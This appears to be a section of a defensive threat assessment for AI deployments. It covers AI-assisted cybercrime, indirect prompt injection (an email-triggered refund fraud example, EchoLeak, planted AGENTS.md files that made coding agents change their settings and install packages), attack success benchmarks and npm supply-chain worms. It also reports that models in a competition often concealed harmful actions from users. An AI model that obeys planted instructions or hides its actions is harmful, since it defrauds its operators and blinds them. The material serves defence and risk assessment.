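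CrowdStrike can see attacks that never become public, because its software runs on its customers' machines. It sees little of what happens at other organisations, and it sells protection against the attackers it describes. Its announcement reports a 171 per cent rise in cloud-related crime but does not give the starting number of cases. More usefully, it reports that 88 per cent of the attacks CrowdStrike saw on weaknesses with public demonstration code came within 48 hours of the code's release. The example firm's two-year-old PDF program would be a very easy target by that standard.

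*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69 per cent had used Claude to develop attack capabilities, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 per cent, had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Guru, Moix and Klein gave each account a risk score by adding up scores for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score grew from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second.

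The 832 accounts aren't a random sample, even of the accounts Anthropic banned, because it chose ones with enough detail to classify. The sample also leaves out attackers Anthropic failed to notice and activity on other companies' models, which Vapor Panda mostly used. Anthropic acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the increase. Verizon's 2026 breach report includes some of the same results, so it isn't independent evidence for them. The cases in Anthropic's September report are even less representative, because the company picked them for being notable and new.

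None of these totals counts attacks on AI systems separately. They help an assessor estimate how often each group attacks a given type of organisation, but the assessor must then judge whether that group would want anything the AI system can access.

### How AI changes the link between skill and reach

AI assistance has made it harder to infer an attacker's resources from the scale of an attack. Defenders used to assume that anyone who could break into dozens of organisations, write custom tools and sort through the stolen data probably had a skilled team. The evidence differs on how much AI weakens that assumption.

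Aur0ra, a ransomware gang that appeared in 2026, accidentally left a server open to the internet. The Times of Israel's *Tel Aviv-based firm helps uncover Russian-speaking hackers’ use of SpaceX’s AI tool*, a Reuters story, describes what the security companies Gambit Security and CloudSek found on it. In 28 chat sessions between 8 April and 21 May, the hackers used the AI coding assistant Cursor while breaking into at least seven companies. The victims included a Belgian maker of cleaning products, a German garage-door manufacturer and an American title insurer. CloudSek counted at least 20 victims overall but didn't determine how many of the attacks involved AI.

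Gambit's director of threat intelligence thought the assistant had probably made the hackers 30 to 50 per cent faster, but they already knew how to run a ransomware attack. Reuters couldn't establish how much the assistant had contributed to the break-ins.

CrowdStrike's study of four previously unreported groups, published in October 2026, suggests a larger change. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026) describes them:

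- The first group broke into at least 15 medical institutions in Argentina and took credentials and patient records. It had one agent to set the direction and another to carry out the work.
- The second chose more than 20 targets around the world and got into government bodies in two countries.
- The third had the least skill and only a limited grasp of basic security. It gave an AI coding agent 819 ready-made sets of instructions from a public collection and still broke into government and private organisations.
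- The fourth, which used Russian, started a seven-stage attack with a single command and stole data on the corporate customers of an American company that sells customer-management software.

*Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that two of the groups broke into numerous organisations with only simple software around the model. CrowdStrike concludes that the main obstacle to a larger campaign is now the cost of running the model rather than the engineering. Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word (unrelated to login tokens), though an attacker with a stolen access key pays nothing. In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, that would cost 1,400 dollars, which is more than a level 1 attacker's budget for the whole operation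 but well within a level 2 attacker's.

The third group is the strongest evidence that a novice can now get results that used to require training. But CrowdStrike could study all four groups only because they had left their attack software in publicly accessible directories, and researchers learned about Aur0ra through a similar mistake. Careful attackers are less likely to be in the sample, so it may overstate beginners' share of AI-assisted crime. CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that AI is turning basic break-ins into a commodity. It considers it possible that low-skilled attackers will match the scale of organised crime or state-linked groups within twelve months.

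Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.28, between an attacker's technical skill and the other parts of the risk score. Skill therefore accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in those parts (0.28 squared). This fits the idea that skill matters less than before, but the correlation would also look weaker than it is if investigators never noticed unskilled users who achieved nothing. The score measures how worrying the use of AI was rather than whether the attack succeeded.

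People still make the most important choices. In Anthropic's cases, they picked the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious compromises, a human directed every step. The methods were familiar, such as stolen credentials and unpatched devices. A firm that has dealt with these weaknesses doesn't need a new kind of defence just because an AI agent is looking for them.

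AI changes which targets are worth an attacker's time. Suppose a fraudster has a one-in-fifty chance of getting 50,000 euros out of the example firm through a hundred false refunds. The expected gain is 1,000 euros. If the attempt takes 2,000 euros' worth of work, a sensible criminal won't bother. If AI reduces that cost to 500 euros, the attempt becomes worthwhile, even though the firm's defences are no weaker. It was never very safe for a firm to assume it was too small to interest attackers, and it is becoming less safe.

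An assessor should also read the staff numbers in the table of RAND levels as amounts of work, some of which software can now do. GTG-50029 was one person, which would suggest level 1 or 2 by head count alone, but the campaign produced what a small professional team might have achieved a few years earlier.

### A ranking for three deployments

The list below ranks the groups by the damage they would probably cause over a few years, based on both how often they attack and how much they could destroy or steal. The ranking is a judgement from the evidence above, and the reasons matter more than the exact order.

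| Deployment | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot without access to records | Criminals | Hacktivists | Insiders | States |
| Company agent with access to records | Criminals | Insiders | Hacktivists | States |
| Frontier developer | States | Insiders | Criminals | Hacktivists |

For a public chatbot that can't open any records, criminals come first because they already search the internet for model access, which is almost the only thing it has worth stealing. Hacktivists come second because everyone can see an outage or an embarrassing answer. For a chatbot run by a ministry or a political party, they would probably come first. Insiders could misuse the access key or alter the chatbot's instructions. A state would gain almost nothing from an attack. The owner should mainly prepare for levels 1 and 2.

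The example firm's agent is more attractive to criminals because it holds 200,000 records and can pay refunds. Insiders rank above hacktivists because staff already have much of the access an outsider would need to gain, and a seller of household appliances is an unlikely political target. States rank last as deliberate attackers, though the firm could still install a component that a state has poisoned. The firm can reasonably plan for attacks up to Level 3, with most attempts well below that.

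States are the most serious threat to a frontier developer, one of the few companies building the most capable models, although criminals probably make more attempts. States can pursue a single target for years, and a developer can't take back model weights or research once someone has copied them. Insiders are a close second, and the two threats overlap because a foreign service may find it cheaper to recruit an engineer than to break in. Criminals can steal customers' keys and extort money, but that loss is easier to repair. Hacktivists can take a service offline and cost the developer revenue, as the outages of November 2023 suggest, but an outage leaves the model and research intact.

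## Attacks through the content an AI system reads

Anyone can try to influence the example firm's agent by sending it an email. The agent reads every message and can act on it before an employee sees it. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the model follows part of that text as an instruction.

### From an email to a refund

Suppose a fraudster who has never bought anything from the firm emails a complaint about a washing machine. Most of the email reads like any other complaint, but he has written a few lines to look like instructions from the firm to refund 480 euros without checking the order.

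1. The mail server accepts the message, as it does from everybody. The email contains no malware, so a virus scanner has nothing to find.
2. The firm's program adds the text to the context, below the system prompt.
3. The model produces its output. If the attack fails, this might be a request to look up the order, which doesn't exist. If the attack works, it is a request for a refund of 480 euros.
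4. The program calls the refund tool with the firm's payment key. The tool's code compares the amount with the 500-euro limit and pays.
5. The agent sends a polite confirmation, and the program saves a note in memory. If the note repeats the fraudster's text, it may influence the agent again when he next writes.

The mail server, the program and the refund tool worked as their developers intended. The fraud succeeded because the rule about checking orders existed only in the system prompt.

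The same method can steal data. The fraudster's text might tell the agent to retrieve another customer's record and then send an email containing it. If he can alter a courier's tracking page, he could also put the text there, so that an innocent customer's question about a parcel sets off the attack. In its system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic points out that one such text on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it. The attacker doesn't have to know whose agents those are.

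### The confused deputy

The fraudster used the authority of a program that had the payment key, without ever having the key himself. Security specialists call such a program a confused deputy, meaning that someone with fewer privileges can get it to act on his behalf. Two-factor login and new passwords don't help, because the attacker never logs in. The payment service's records will show an ordinary refund from the firm's own account.

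Confused deputies also occur in ordinary software, where developers can usually fix them. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) describes one in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waited for a click before running one of nine built-in tasks, but Manifold Security found that it never checked whether the click came from the user. Another browser extension could therefore forge a click and make Claude read the user's email. This attack needs no injected text, and a reliable check on the click would stop it.

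An agent that reads strangers' emails is hard to protect from prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He thinks developers can reduce the risk but can't remove it.

### Why the database remedy doesn't carry over

A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far. The system prompt and the fraudster's email both reach it as tokens, and it has no built-in way to separate commands from material to work on. Developers can mark outside text as data, run a detector over it, or train the model to give priority to the system prompt. David C accepts that such measures can make attacks harder, but they all try to impose a distinction that the technology lacks.

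Customer service adds a difficulty because the agent should respond to customers' requests. If a customer writes that she would rather have a new kettle than a refund, the agent has to take that into account, so a filter that removed every request from incoming mail would make the agent useless.

NIST's taxonomy compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack on databases. David C considers the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The developer writes the command in advance and leaves a gap for a value, such as a customer's name. The database engine treats whatever a visitor types into the gap as a value and never as a command, so the protection works for every possible input.

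Language models have no equivalent, so David C thinks prompt injection may never go away in the same sense. He advises developers to assume that an attacker can directly use any tool the model can call, and to limit the damage with ordinary code. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use of a language model. He also fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them.

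Others are more hopeful that system design can prevent these attacks. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft developed FIDES to prevent indirect prompt injection through fixed rules rather than the model's judgement. It uses information flow control, in which software tracks where data came from and restricts what that data may affect. Such a system could stop a stranger's email from triggering a refund, even if the email confuses the model.

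These two positions are closer than they seem. David C also recommends fixed limits outside the model and cites design work by researchers at Google and ETH. He doubts that anyone can stop a model from following malicious instructions in the content it reads, and the researchers try to prevent harm when it does.

The main question is how much useful work an agent can still do under these limits. David C likes a rule from a discussion between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model that processes someone's text keeps only the privileges that person has. A stranger can't issue refunds, so an agent reading a stranger's email couldn't either. The example firm would then need employees or fixed code to approve refunds, though it bought the agent partly to avoid that work. The agent might also still give a customer false warranty terms from a tampered document,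 since its replies have to draw on what it reads.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can draw on a company's internal documents and mail. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could use a single email to extract data from Copilot's context without the victim clicking on anything. The researchers called the vulnerability EchoLeak and described it as the first "zero-click" vulnerability in an AI system.

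Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak*, a case study of the vulnerability, that the attack chained together ways around more than one of Microsoft's defences, including a classifier for detecting injected prompts. A product with several layers of protection can therefore still fail.

Microsoft finished patching EchoLeak in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and told customers they didn't need to do anything, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence that criminals had used it. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that a major commercial product was vulnerable, but it is not a known case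 of data theft.

Willison (2025) had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products. He attributes them to a combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. The example firm's agent has all three, since it can open 200,000 records, reads mail from anyone and can write to any address. If the firm allowed the agent to write only to the address on a customer's file, a thief would find it much harder to get someone else's record by email. That wouldn't prevent refund fraud, which doesn't require private data to leave the firm.

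### The planted AGENTS.md file

Coding agents write and run programs, and they look for instructions in the folder where they are working. OpenAI's Codex reads a text file called AGENTS.md, and Anthropic's Claude Code reads one called CLAUDE.md. A project's own developers normally write these files.

Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) describes a 22 October 2026 report by the security company Forever Security. The company's software had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing function-color, a malicious package from npm, a public library of ready-made code. Forever traced the instruction to install it to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder.

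Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* explains that a website can save a file to that folder without the user's approval. Operating systems ask before running a downloaded program, but they have no such protection for plain text files, and a coding agent may follow instructions in one.

Forever then tested the file itself, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malware. When the researchers opened Codex in the Downloads folder and gave it any task, it first changed its own settings and then installed the package. This happened in more than 90 per cent of attempts. The new settings applied to the whole computer, so later sessions in other folders also ran the attacker's command.

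The researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code, with instructions to change a setting so that the agent's traffic would go through their server. Claude Code made the change about half the time. The traffic included the user's login token, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account. In about a fifth of tests, they could also run code on the machine within the same session.

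The two percentages don't show which product is safer, because the files and the goals were different. Neither Mynavi News nor Help Net Security gives the number of attempts, so the percentages could come from ten trials or a thousand. They also apply only to agents opened in the folder with the planted file. Codex follows such a file only if it already trusts the folder, which it does once the user has worked there. Forever sells software that monitors AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the danger, but it does say that users can protect themselves for free by keeping agents out of the Downloads folder and reading any instruction files they didn't write.

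Nobody knows how the customer's file arrived. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers assume it came from a website. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that Bleeping Computer, a security news site, checked a demonstration in which a web page saved a harmless file this way, so the route works whether or not the attacker used it. Clubic also says Forever counted more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions that its customers had started from the Downloads folder, so the habit isn't especially rare among them.

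Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is doing its job. OpenAI had already responded to a related finding in NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, in which testers used a malicious code library to write an AGENTS.md file that Codex then followed. OpenAI said this added no significant risk, since a compromised library is already dangerous. That answer is reasonable for NVIDIA's test, but it doesn't cover a file from a website, where the attacker has no code on the machine beforehand.

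### Success rates measured in 2026

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach a predefined goal. It means little unless readers also know how many attempts were made and whether the attacker could revise an attack after seeing it fail. Tests that use only fixed attacks can make a model look safer than it is.

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models from 2025. About 3.2 per cent of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, and every model failed at least some of the time.

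The table compares that competition with two sets of fixed attacks and with the adaptive tests in the Opus 5 system card. The Opus 5 figures are for the model with extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons before answering.

| Test and source | Attempts | Could the attacker adapt? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, Dziemian and colleagues | About 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5; 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 0.5% for Opus 4.5; 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
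| Replay of successful competition attacks, Dziemian and colleagues | 2,679 per model | No | 2.5% for Opus 4.5; 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic | One try from a set of 1,130 attacks | No | 0.2% for Opus 5; 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| The same benchmark, Anthropic | Up to 15 tries | No | 2.0% for Opus 5; 16.5% for Muse Spark; 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Coding, Anthropic | 8,000 (200 in each of 40 scenarios) | Only on earlier models | 0.56% for Opus 5; 0.18% with added safeguards |
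| Operating a computer screen, Anthropic | 2,800 (200 in each of 14 scenarios) | Yes | 0.54% for Opus 5; 0.25% with added safeguards |
| Browsing the web, Anthropic | 1,290 (10 in each of 129 scenarios) | Anthropic calls the test adaptive | 3.70% for Opus 5; 0% with added safeguards |

Attackers in the competition could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that a stranger writing to the example firm wouldn't have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. A patient fraudster could exchange several emails with the agent, which the competition didn't test.

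In another respect, the competition's rates are too low for the firm's purposes, because in most scenarios an attack counted only if the model also hid it from the user in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and concealed it in about 53 per cent of those cases, which gives the published rate of 8.5 per cent. Opus 4.5 concealed about 24 per cent of its harmful actions, so its rate of 0.5 per cent implies harmful actions in roughly 2 per cent of attempts. The example firm would lose its 480 euros whether or not the agent concealed the action, because nobody reads the agent's reply before the refund tool pays.

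An average can also hide one very weak spot. In the computer-screen test, 0.54 per cent of 2,800 is about 15 successes, all of which came from a single scenario. The success rate was therefore about 7.5 per cent in that scenario and zero in the other 13. The average would understate the risk to a firm using its agent in a situation like the weak scenario.

Attack success rates for one kind of task are a poor guide to the rates for another. When Anthropic's Mythos 5 had no added safeguards, attacks on it succeeded in 0.45 per cent of attempts during coding tasks but 29.7 per cent during browsing tasks. The example agent is closest to the competition's tool-use scenarios, where attackers succeeded in 4.82 per cent of attempts across all models, compared with 2.51 per cent in coding scenarios.

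Anthropic tested its own model and published these results, and it has an obvious interest in comparing well with competitors. Gray Swan built the benchmark with several partners, which partly eases this concern. VentureBeat found that the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta differ too much in what they disclose for a quick comparison.

Models have improved quickly, so attack success rates from even a year ago are mostly of historical interest. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that in a Gray Swan test in November 2025, a single strong attack got through Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases, rising to 63 per cent with a hundred attempts. VentureBeat reported that when Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a screen without safeguards, the success rate rose from 17.8 per cent at the first attempt to 78.6 per cent by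 the 200th. These tests differ from the newer ones, so their results can't be compared directly with those of later models. In Anthropic's browsing test, which does allow a direct comparison, the rate without safeguards fell from 31.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 to 3.70 per cent for Opus 5.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its hopeful title on the zero in that test. The article also cites OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Both claims could be right, because Anthropic's result covers 129 scenarios in its own product, with detectors on incoming content and a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. The example firm runs its own program around a rented model, so it can't assume it has the same protection.

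A low success rate can still be enough for a fraudster. If one attempt in 200 succeeded against the example agent, he could expect one false refund from 200 emails, which is 4 per cent of the firm's daily mail. Sending them would cost him very little. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may reveal them early. The firm will notice only if it records these calls and somebody reads the records.

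### Attacks outside laboratories

Published evidence of real attacks is much scarcer than evidence from tests. The figure people are most likely to see comes from CrowdStrike (2026), which announced in February that attackers had injected malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations. The prompts made the tools generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency.

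CrowdStrike doesn't explain how the prompts reached the tools. They may have arrived in content that the tools read, but the description would also fit malware already on a computer that sent prompts to an AI tool it found there. CrowdStrike also doesn't say how many organisations it examined, so nobody can turn the 90 into a rate. The announcement does show that attackers have used prompts against AI tools in dozens of real organisations.

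Individual cases are more informative. In a real injection attack, the extortionist whom Anthropic labels GTG-50020 planted instructions that made an AI vendor's sandbox disclose working credentials. The AGENTS.md file was also a real attack, but Forever's software interrupted it.

The case of Cline, an AI coding assistant, is less certain. Cline's developers used a Claude-based agent to sort problem reports from the public, and security researcher Adnan Khan found that anyone with an account on the code-hosting site GitHub could send it a report that would let them steal the project's publishing credentials. The agent had far more permissions than its task needed. On 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline, which users downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on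 Developer Systems* (2026) says it wasn't clear who was responsible. The timing makes injection plausible, but it doesn't prove that the thief used the method Khan found.

A field experiment suggests that many agents would be open to attack. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes researchers who examined the documentation that websites on 6,214 domains provide for AI agents. On 120 of those domains, the documentation pointed to packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names and offered packages that reported back when installed. A Fortune 500 company's systems reported back within an hour, followed by a few dozen more. This wasn't prompt injection in the strict sense, because the documentation was mistaken rather than malicious, but it does show that agents inside real companies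 installed software because a web page mentioned it.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for attacking AI agents in this way. Such tools could let less skilled attackers try the method, but their development isn't evidence of successful thefts.

The number of attacks could be much higher than the few documented cases. A successful injection may leave no compromised login or malware, and in the competition, models often concealed what they had done. The example firm might record a false refund as an ordinary mistake. A few weeks of the agent's emails and tool calls would give the firm's assessor a better estimate of how often outsiders attempt these attacks than CrowdStrike's count would.

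## Malware and compromised components

A supply-chain attack reaches its target through a component or supplier the target trusts. An injection attack starts when the agent reads something from outside, but a malicious component may already have been on the firm's server for weeks because the firm's own developers installed it. The attacker doesn't have to deceive the model, since the malicious code already runs alongside the mailbox account and the payment key.

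### From publisher to running system

Suppose the example firm's developers need a small package for formatting dates. A volunteer writes it, and an automated build system tests it and uploads it to npm. The firm's build system downloads it, together with any packages it depends on, and copies everything to the rented server. The package usually has the same access there as the rest of the program, so a date formatter could read the payment key.

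An attacker could steal the volunteer's login, take over either build system, or publish a lookalike package under a similar name. Because npm lets packages run a script during installation, malware can start before the firm's developers call any of the package's functions.

Model files can also contain code that a developer downloading a model's weights does not expect. Some formats, notably those based on Python's pickle, store instructions for rebuilding the data. The loading program carries out these instructions, and an attacker can add one that runs a command of his choice. The example firm rents its model and loads no such files in its daily work, but a developer might load one when trying out a free model on the test copy.

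A local MCP server is a package that the firm installs, and carries the usual risks of a package. A remote MCP server runs on the publisher's machines, and the firm sees only the tool descriptions and the results. The model reads the descriptions to decide which tool to call, so a malicious publisher can hide instructions in them, an attack called tool poisoning.

An agent skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a task such as handling returns. Skills can be dangerous even without malicious code. Aikido, a security company, found 237 code repositories containing skills that told agents to run a package that didn't exist. Its researcher registered the name before an attacker could, then saw one to four downloads a day, apparently from agents following the skill. All 237 repositories had copied the mistake from the same original.

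Coding assistants also read settings files. The planted AGENTS.md file worked only if a model followed its text, but some settings make the software run a command whenever a developer opens the project. Both worms described below exploited settings files that do this.

### Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma

A worm is malware that spreads copies of itself. Build systems are unusually vulnerable to worms because they download and run new code without anyone reviewing it, and they often hold the credentials for publishing the firm's own packages. Malware in one package can steal those credentials, add itself to every package they control, and spread when other build systems download those packages. If each infected system controlled five packages, and ten other publishers installed each of them, one infection would lead to 50 more, and those would lead to 2,500. Real worms don't follow this pattern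 exactly because many publishers install the same packages and registries remove infected versions.

The security company Tenable attributes the Mini Shai-Hulud worm to a group called TeamPCP in *Mini Shai-Hulud*, its guide to the campaign. The worm hit packages from the software company SAP in April 2026, according to Silva's *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*. A much larger wave on 11 May included TanStack, a family of popular web-development packages. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions in six minutes.

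Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* describes how an attacker compromised TanStack's official build without stealing a password, by chaining three known kinds of weakness. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, and TanStack's build system ran code from such proposals with too many privileges. This let the attacker leave altered files in a cache that the official build later used. The malicious code then ran in that build and read a publishing token from the machine's memory.

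The packages therefore carried valid provenance, a signed record of the source and build system that produced them. The record was accurate because the genuine build system had produced the packages containing the malware.

VentureBeat put the total within 48 hours at 172 packages and 403 malicious versions across npm and its Python equivalent, PyPI. Silva counted 169 packages on npm alone, which is consistent with that total. SC Media, summarising an OWASP report, says the packages had more than 518 million downloads. That figure is a measure of the packages' popularity, and far fewer machines must have been infected.

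Two of those machines belonged to OpenAI employees. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the malware took limited credential material from code repositories that the two employees could access. The repositories also held the certificates that identify OpenAI's apps as genuine, so the company replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their apps. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software. OpenAI had already begun to block package versions below a minimum age, but the two devices hadn't yet received the setting, which the company says would have prevented the download.

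Uninstalling an infected package didn't remove the worm. According to VentureBeat, the worm had added commands to the project's settings for Claude Code and the code editor VS Code, and the commands ran each time someone opened the project. These settings are stored with the project's own files, so deleting and reinstalling all the packages doesn't change them.

The second worm, Miasma, appeared at the end of May. Microsoft (2026) found it in more than 90 versions of 32 Red Hat packages. The attackers had published these versions through Red Hat's legitimate build system, so their provenance was again authentic. Three of the packages have names ending in "mcp" and are presumably MCP servers, so a firm could have been infected by adding a tool to its agent.

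Miasma collected credentials for code repositories, cloud services and package registries, then published infected versions of the software its victims maintained. It also left a decoy token whose revocation could trigger the deletion of the owner's files. VentureBeat mentions a similar trap in the earlier worm. Anyone cleaning up after either worm should disconnect the machine before revoking tokens, although revoking them is the natural first reaction.

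SC Media reports that the outbreak led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories. Dataminr, a company that tracks emerging risks, counted a further 57 npm packages with at least 286 malicious versions. On 9 June somebody published what they claimed was Miasma's complete code, with components aimed at 15 AI coding agents. Mini Shai-Hulud's code had become public less than a month earlier, so new attacks with either worm could come from people other than its original operators.

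### The Mastra attack

On 17 June 2026 an attacker used one npm account to publish new versions of almost all the packages in Mastra, a toolkit for building agents. Choda (2026) writes that the account belonged to a former contributor who had kept publishing rights long after leaving the project. CrowdStrike counted 131 affected packages, while SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Blamed for Mastra NPM Supply Chain Attack* reports 141, published within 45 minutes.

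The attacker had prepared a lookalike of dayjs, a date library with 57 million downloads a week. According to Microsoft's reconstruction (2026), the first version contained only the real library's harmless code. A second version with malware followed about 18 hours later, and the altered Mastra packages came 19 minutes after that. The altered packages specified the harmless version or any later compatible one, so npm installed the malicious version. A reviewer who looked up the specified version number would have found only harmless code.

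The malware ran during installation. It checked browsers for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, copied the browsing history, listed the installed programs and set itself to restart at each login. On some machines the attackers then installed a second backdoor that gave them lasting control. Microsoft attributes the campaign with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that mainly steals cryptocurrency. The group probably chose Mastra to reach its users, since nothing Microsoft describes was designed to change how the victims' agents behaved. But a developer's machine often holds model access keys and customer data too, and the attackers could run any code on it.

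Earlier versions of the main Mastra package came from the project's automated build system, but somebody published the malicious version by hand, from an account with an anonymous email address. A firm that accepted only packages with the usual provenance would have rejected that version, though the same rule would have let in the infected packages from TanStack and Red Hat.

### What Ox Security counted

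Ox Security, which sells software-security products, examined 542,207 components between July and October 2026. They came from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports these results for the components that Ox flagged as suspicious:

| Finding | Flagged MCP servers | Flagged agent skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |

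44 per cent of the skills contained instructions to send data out. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss these instructions, because they are plain text and the agent already has permission to send the data.

The 22 per cent is a share of the servers Ox flagged, not of all MCP servers. If Ox had examined 10,000 servers and flagged 100, 22 servers would contain an injection, or 0.22 per cent of the total. If it had flagged 1,000, the share would be 2.2 per cent. Infosecurity Magazine gives neither the number of flagged servers nor the rules for flagging them, so its figures don't show how common poisoned servers are. At least 62 per cent of the flagged servers showed neither problem in the table, so Ox must have flagged them for something else. Ox also has some reason to flag generously, because it sells scanners.

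The same caution applies to CrowdStrike's finding that 87 per cent of the registry threats it identified in early 2026 involved npm packages. The figure is npm's share of those threats, and the vast majority of npm packages may still be harmless.

Snyk, another security company, audited 3,984 skills and confirmed that 76 of them, or 1.9 per cent, were malicious, according to Obot AI's *The New Supply Chain Frontier*. The report also mentions 1,467 "malicious payloads", but that is 37 per cent of the skills scanned, almost exactly the share that it says had a flaw of any kind. Most of the 1,467 were probably the result of carelessness rather than malice.

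MCP marketplaces don't reliably filter out malicious servers. getcommit.dev's *MCP's Security Crisis Is Architectural, Not Accidental* describes a test in which Ox submitted a malicious demonstration server to 11 marketplaces, and nine accepted it. The example firm shouldn't treat a listing as evidence that anyone has checked the server.

### Malware that consults a language model

Most malware contains all its commands when it arrives, so a virus scanner can look for them. A few newer malware programs get some of their commands from a language model while they run.

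Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists five malware families with AI features. One of them, FRUITSHELL, contains text meant to mislead AI-based scanners and isn't described as calling a model. The other four do use one:

- PROMPTFLUX asks Google's Gemini to rewrite its code so that scanners won't recognise it. It was experimental and couldn't yet compromise a device.
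- PROMPTLOCK, a demonstration of ransomware, has a model write the scripts that search for and encrypt files. It was experimental too.
- PROMPTSTEAL pretends to be an image generator while a model writes commands for collecting documents. The Russian state group APT28 used it against Ukraine.
- QUIETVAULT steals developers' tokens, then gives a prompt to AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to find more secrets. Google saw it in real operations.

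The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes HONESTCUE, malware that obtains code from Gemini and runs it in memory without saving it to disk. Google thought it was probably a proof of concept by one person or a small group. The May 2026 edition describes PROMPTSPY, an Android program that sends Gemini the layout of the phone's screen and receives instructions on where to tap. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its Play store.

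Three of these six model-calling families were therefore experiments or probable experiments, and Google had confirmed the use of two in operations. By comparison, the worms infected hundreds of packages without calling a model. The working model-calling examples did what other malware already does, such as copying documents and stealing tokens.

This kind of malware is also vulnerable because it needs access to a model. Google could disable accounts and other assets behind the programs that used Gemini. The example firm's server normally contacts only one model provider, so traffic to any other provider would be a reason to investigate. QUIETVAULT is harder to spot this way because it works through an assistant the victim already uses.

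### Checks and their gaps

No single check would have stopped all the attacks above, and some of the checks conflict with each other.

| Check | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the version of every package | Unexpected updates, as in the Mastra attack | A version that was already malicious when the firm chose it |
| Waiting several days before installing new versions | Malware that other people discover quickly | Malware that stays hidden for longer |
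| Blocking installation scripts | Code that runs during installation | Code that runs when the program loads the package |
| Checking signatures and provenance | Releases from outside the usual build system | Malware added inside that build system |
| Using safer model formats | Commands hidden in a weights file | Harmful behaviour trained into the model, or separate scripts supplied with it |
| Loading components in isolation | Theft and damage during the trial | Malware that acts only on the live system |

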